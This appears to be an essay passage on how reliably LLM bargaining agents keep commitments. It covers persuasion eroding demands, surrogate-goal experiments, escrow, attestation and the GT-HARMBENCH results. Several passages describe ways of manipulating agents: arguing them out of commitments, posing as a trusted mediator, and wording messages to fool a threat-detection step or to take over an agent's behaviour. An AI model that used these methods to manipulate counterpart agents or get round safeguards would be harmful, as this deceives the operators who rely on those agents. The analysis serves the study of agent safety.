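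Erosion helps less in a clash than this calculation suggests, because the calculation fixes both demands in advance. Suppose instead that each side can choose between demanding 0.6 and staying flexible. When *h* is above 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which each side makes the demand with probability 0.2/*h*, which is 25% if *h* is 0.8 and 40% if *h* is 0.5. In both cases, each side makes the demand and holds to it 20% of the time, and an impasse occurs 4% of the time. The sides commit more often when commitments are weaker, and in this example that exactly offsets the lower chance that each commitment holds. Erosion therefore helps mainly when the agents' demands are already fixed, perhaps because each operator wrote its instructions without considering what the other would write.

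Firm commitments don't have to clash in practice either. In one version of Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, both participants dividing €12 could make irrevocable commitments at the same time. Most committed to roughly half, and in the later rounds they lost almost none of the money, while pairs who could not commit continued to lose a significant amount. But the participants were people with an obvious fair division available, and agents told to get as much as possible might not settle on it.

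Erosion also uses up part of the surplus, because it rewards pressing. In the earlier example with a constant 5% chance of success, the buyer's attempts used up a fifth of the surplus on average, even though there was no clash to resolve.

Promises also lose value when they are less likely to hold. In the earlier supplier example, a delivery costs 40 and is worth 100, so a promise that holds 80% of the time gives the two parties an average joint gain of 48. If *h* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the customer won't pay the fixed price of 60, and the whole gain is lost. Even if they can agree on a lower price, the average gain falls to 30. The case for revisable commitments therefore applies to demands, not promises. But a model that can be persuaded to drop its demands is likely to make weaker promises too.

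Erosion of commitments can also undermine the defence against unfair demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, has proposed refusing such demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose a fair split gives each side half of the gains. If the seller demands 0.6, the buyer accepts slightly less than five times in six, which leaves the seller with just under 0.5 on average. If the seller demands 0.8, the buyer accepts slightly less than five times in eight. The seller then has no reason to ask for more than half, and most deals still go through if the two sides merely disagree about what is fair.

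But the buyer gives up 0.4 each time it refuses, so its policy is also a commitment that a persuasive seller can try to undo. If the seller talks the buyer out of half its planned refusals, the seller earns 0.55 on average by demanding 0.6, which makes the demand profitable again. To prevent this, the buyer would have to plan to refuse at least one such demand in three. A buyer that doesn't know how persuadable it is can't tell how many refusals to plan.

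Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, have explored a remedy that doesn't depend on persuasion. Each side makes its demand but commits to renegotiate if the demands are incompatible and the other side has made the same commitment. In the running example, the two sides might agree that if both demands for 0.6 hold, each will get 0.3. They would then lose 0.4 of the surplus instead of all of it.

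Whether a side should demand 0.6 depends on the size of this fallback. If it is 0.3 each, a side facing a completely firm demand still does better to concede and take 0.4. But demanding 0.6 in return is now the better choice whenever *h* is below 0.5, instead of only below 0.2, because each side loses less in a clash. If the fallback were 0.45 each, demanding 0.6 would always be better for both sides. Even so, a renegotiation commitment that holds has an advantage over erosion, because the buyer can't trigger it by arguing. It applies only when both demands have held.

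## What makes an erodible commitment worth more

A customer who has to pay 60 in advance for something worth 100 won't rely on a promise that holds only half the time. The supplier can win the sale by making its promises hold 60% of the time. It can also offer to refund 20 if the promise fails, which lowers the reliability the customer needs to 50%. If the supplier's promises already hold 60% of the time but the customer doesn't believe it, the supplier needs to give the customer a way to check. A seller who has committed to a demand can also make it more expensive for the buyer to press for a concession. The prices and probabilities here and in the examples below are invented.

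### Changing how the agent behaves

Refusal training, a written release policy and a ledger of promises each made some agents more reliable in the experiments described earlier. The behavior involved was fairly simple, such as refusing a request or checking who is cancelling. In bargaining, an agent sometimes needs a more exact disposition, to respond to one kind of threat just as it would to another.

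In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to install a disposition of this kind, called a surrogate goal. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on ads attacking Bob's business unless Bob's agent pulls out of the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

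This protects Bob only if Alice believes that his agent will treat the two threats alike. If she expects the agent to ignore threats to burn money, she will make the threat about the advertisements instead. Even if she believes the agent will treat them alike, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the threat about the advertisements, but they did not include this in their experiments.

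The researchers generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. Each scenario has an ordinary threat, a threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They sampled each model's decision 20 times per threat. A method succeeded if the model gave in to the burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat.

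The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which taught GPT-3.5 to answer a burning threat as it would answer an ordinary one. The third was scaffolding, which is code around the model. The code used one conversation to detect a burning threat, another to translate it into the ordinary threat, and a third to respond to the translation.

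The researchers also checked whether the new goal affected 1,216 decisions about burning money in which nobody made a threat. The last column gives their rough estimates of how far the model's choices moved.

| Method | Match between the two threats | Change in decisions without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no written reasoning | Poor | Over 10% |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5% |
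| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Scaffolding had the fewest side effects because the model handled a message as usual if the first step found no burning threat. The plain prompt lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. But with scaffolding, GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

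The researchers also partly shaped the models' starting behaviour. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, while others often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers had to write longer instructions to correct both habits before they could test anything.

The experiment tested whether developers can install a bargaining disposition, not whether the disposition survives persuasion. Each scenario was a single decision, and nobody argued with the model about it. A good argument against the surrogate goal is easy to find, since burning Alice's money does not actually harm Bob. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model that knew this would be less inclined to give in, which is one reason they kept the explanation out of the final conversation. But the counterpart still writes the message that enters the first conversation, and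 a carefully worded message might confuse the detection step or contain an argument that remains after translation.

### Moving the act outside the conversation

Persuading an agent to abandon a commitment achieves less if something other than the agent carries it out. In escrow, for example, a third party or a program holds money until a condition is met. A smart contract is a program that does this automatically on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain-based trade between agents, gives the example of an agent that hires another to run a computation. The first agent deposits the payment, the second submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the contract checks the proof and pays.

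The example works because software can check the whole job. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that many agreements depend on facts in the physical world, such as the condition of a building. A smart contract can't enforce those terms without a reliable digital source for the facts.

Escrow may also protect the customer's money without making the supplier's agent any more likely to deliver. If the customer gets its whole 60 back after a failure, its threshold for relying on the promise falls from 0.6 to zero. If waiting for the refund costs the customer 10, the threshold is 0.2. In both cases, a rival can still talk the supplier's agent out of delivering. Escrow secures the act itself only when the program can carry it out, as it can with a payment.

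*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a stricter design. The agent has to submit each action with a formal proof that it respects the contract. A separate checker runs the action if the proof is valid and otherwise sends back the reason for rejecting it. The checker releases the escrow without anyone's approval once the agent proves that it has reached the goal, and refunds it if the deadline comes first. The contract's clauses hold even if text the agent reads takes over its behaviour. The checker can confirm that an agent booked a hotel room within budget, but not that the room is quiet.

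A fixed rule has the same limit. Software can block any price that would leave the seller less than 0.8, but that doesn't stop the agent from adding free delivery or extra units. A buyer that can't lower the price will ask for those instead.

The discount returns if the agent can reopen or bypass the rule. Suppose the seller's agent would abandon its demand in 40% of negotiations but needs approval to do so. If the approver always agrees, *h* is still 0.6. An approver that granted eight requests for every one it refused, like the chief executive agent in *Project Vend*, would raise *h* only to 0.64. One that granted one request in four would raise *h* to 0.9, provided the buyer couldn't also persuade the approver.

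The operator may also be able to get around the device. Chan and colleagues note that if a commitment device modifies an agent's weights so that it takes a certain action, the user can still shut the agent down. Trusted hardware offers some protection against tampering by isolating a program within part of a processor, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter it while it runs.

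*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how trusted hardware could let an AI agent credibly commit to forgetting something, which people can't do. An inventor may not want to reveal an idea before a buyer pays, and the buyer may not want to pay before seeing it. The buyer's agent could inspect the idea inside trusted hardware that deletes it if there is no deal. Nobody can persuade the agent to use the idea after it has been deleted, but the idea is at risk until then if the agent can send messages out. Attackers have also extracted secrets from trusted hardware by measuring side effects such as timing.

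Agents may also write bad contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test in which language-model agents negotiate their own contracts, in forms from formal code to ordinary language, and reports that the agents perform poorly in asymmetric settings. Strict enforcement makes a bad contract worse for whoever agreed to it. It also gives a counterpart more reason to argue about the terms beforehand, because the counterpart can't argue the agent out of the contract once it's signed.

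### Making pressure more expensive

Fees, delays and limits on repeated attempts work only if the seller's software can recognise a buyer who comes back under another name. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The link need not be public, and an intermediary could reveal it only when necessary. A seller could then count every attempt a buyer makes, across all the buyer's agents and conversations.

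This proposal is untested and would leave gaps. A buyer could ask an associate to try in its place, or learn from other buyers which arguments had worked. Fees and limits would also affect customers who are not pressing the agent, such as one reporting a mistake in an order.

### Compensating the counterpart for a failure

A refund or a forfeited deposit makes it safer to rely on a promise, but does not necessarily make the promise more likely to hold. Suppose delivery costs the supplier 40 and it pays the customer an amount *F* whenever it fails to deliver. Its average profit from a sale at 60 is

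60 − 40 × *h* − *F* × (1 − *h*)

If *F* is below 40, the supplier earns more by failing than by delivering, so the refund of 30 in the earlier example would give it a reason to neglect its agent's reliability. If *F* is 50, the customer's threshold is 20%, and the supplier gains 1 for each ten-percentage-point rise in *h*.

The operator pays the penalty, but the agent decides whether to give in. A house buyer who would lose a $5,000 bet by agreeing to a higher price is likely to remember the bet when the seller asks for more. An agent may ignore a penalty unless its instructions or training make it take the penalty into account. The penalty may therefore affect *h* mainly by giving the operator a reason to train the agent better or add a rule in code.

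A penalty for abandoning a committed demand has to go to someone other than the buyer, as in the house buyer's bet. If the buyer received the money, they could return it as part of the deal.

Operators may also have to compensate people under ordinary law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. According to another page on the same website, the policy didn't cover requests made after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

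Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why the customer should have checked one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

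The case gives limited support for relying on an agent's promise. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline carelessly gave inaccurate information and the customer reasonably relied on it. It did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract. The customer had also asked an honest question, whereas someone who spent an hour talking an agent into a discount might find it harder to show reasonable reliance. The tribunal also isn't a court, as Business Law Today points out.

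The amount of compensation matters as well as the principle. The customer recovered a few hundred dollars fifteen months after buying the tickets. In the formula for relying on a promise, *S* is the compensation minus the delay and effort of obtaining it, and it should also account for the chance of losing the case.

*The Agent Economy* argues that agents need smart contracts because nobody can sue an agent. *Moffatt* shows that a customer may be able to recover money from the company behind an agent, if the customer knows which company that is. Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could supply this information and serve as evidence that an agent made a contract on someone's behalf. They leave open when the law should enforce commitments between agents.

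### What the counterpart can verify

Raising *h* adds no bargaining power if the counterpart can't tell, because the counterpart acts on the *h* it believes. Suppose a supplier spends 5 per sale on safeguards that raise *h* from 0.5 to 0.8. The customer doesn't buy if it still believes *h* is 0.5, but if it can verify the improvement, it buys and gains 20 on average, while the supplier makes 23 after paying for the safeguards. Describing the safeguards isn't enough, since a supplier without any could give the same description.

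A hidden improvement in *h* can hurt a seller with a committed demand. Suppose the seller demands 0.8, a refused offer lapses, and the buyer presses because it believes *h* is 0.5. If the true *h* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the seller's average falls from 0.25 to 0.10, because it now turns away more buyers. If a refused offer stays open instead, the buyer still presses, but more of its attempts fail, so the seller gains.

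Trusted hardware can help with verification by signing a statement of which program it is running, a method called remote attestation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this to guardrails, which are programs that screen what an agent reads and writes. A public program wraps the agent and returns a signed document with each reply, so the user can verify that the reply passed through the guardrail while the agent stays private. A seller might use the same method to prove that software blocks every deal below 0.8 without showing the buyer its agent's instructions.

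Attesting the agent proves less. According to *AI Identity* (2026), trusted hardware runs whatever code it receives, so attestation can't establish that the agent's intent is legitimate. Knowing the intent wouldn't be enough either, because a sincere commitment can still erode. Attestation is more useful combined with a test record, because it can confirm that the agent in the deal has the same weights and starting instructions as the one that passed the tests. In the earlier example of a customer expecting six rivals, ruling out an update would raise the estimate of *h* from 0.61 to 0.64.

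The check has to cover more than the model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that it should also cover the agent's tools, its access to data and what it is authorised to do. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a system that compares an agent's model, tools and written instructions with approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if anything differs. The simulation doesn't produce signed reports for an outside party. It also checks only once, when a request first arrives, so an agent could pass and still concede after twenty messages.

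Reading about a safeguard can change an agent's behaviour even if nothing enforces the safeguard. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as an arms race or a hospital trial, in which two parties each choose between two actions. Each model recommended an action for each party. The researchers then added text about commitment devices and other arrangements, in four wordings each, and tested six models. Without the added text, the models recommended the pair of actions with the highest combined payoff in 62% of cases.

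Giving the model contract text, which stated that the other party had made a binding agreement to take the cooperative action, raised the success rate by only 3 percentage points. Text stating that a trusted mediator recommended that action raised it by 31 points. Part of that larger gain may come from models' tendency to follow advice, which a counterpart could exploit by posing as a mediator.

In the scenarios based on the game of chicken, the contract text raised the share of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%. A non-binding message that the other side would swerve raised it to 26%. Both sides had read the same assurance, and going straight is the best reply to someone who is sure to swerve. If the contracts had been binding, both drivers would have swerved, but the contracts existed only as text. A commitment to give way can therefore invite the other side to exploit it, which is disastrous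 if the commitment doesn't hold.

Cobben and colleagues tested how models respond to being told about a contract, not whether a contract makes an agent keep its commitment under pressure. One version warned the model that it would pay a penalty for deviating, and that version improved outcomes overall. But each decision was a single choice, and nobody tried to argue the model out of it.

### Allowing for release and mistakes

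A device that no one can undo would raise *h* to 1, but it would also carry out promises nobody wants kept. In Wei and colleagues' company chat, it would book Alice's room even after she had cancelled the meeting. The software therefore needs to accept a release from Alice or someone she has authorised, and to confirm who sent it without relying on the agent's judgement. For a committed demand, it should not accept a release from the buyer.

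Agents also make commitments by mistake. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that misunderstands its user and commits money to a project the user doesn't support. They propose rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions after a malfunction or an attack. But a rollback gives the operator a way out of a promise it regrets. If a supplier's agent keeps 80% of its promises and the supplier then reverses one in ten of those as mistakes, the customer should use an *h* of 0.72.

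When an agent has committed to a demand, the operator could correct the minimum price for later negotiations but not for the one in progress. The buyer then gains nothing in the current deal by persuading the operator that the price is wrong. The drawback is that the deal may fall through if the price really is wrong.

The operator could have the option to cancel its agent's promise by paying a set price. Suppose a customer has paid a supplier 60 for a delivery worth 100 to the customer. The supplier's agent misread the address, so the delivery would cost the supplier 200 instead of 40. If the supplier can cancel by paying the customer 100, the customer is as well off as if the goods had arrived, and the supplier saves 100. When delivery costs the usual 40, the supplier has no reason to claim a mistake, because cancelling costs more than delivering. It would cancel to serve another customer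 only if that customer paid more than 100 for the same delivery.

If software makes the payment automatically, the customer is also protected when a rival merely talks the supplier's agent into cancelling. But it is hard to set the amount in advance, because the customer has a reason to claim that the delivery is worth more than 100 and may be able to persuade the agent to agree.
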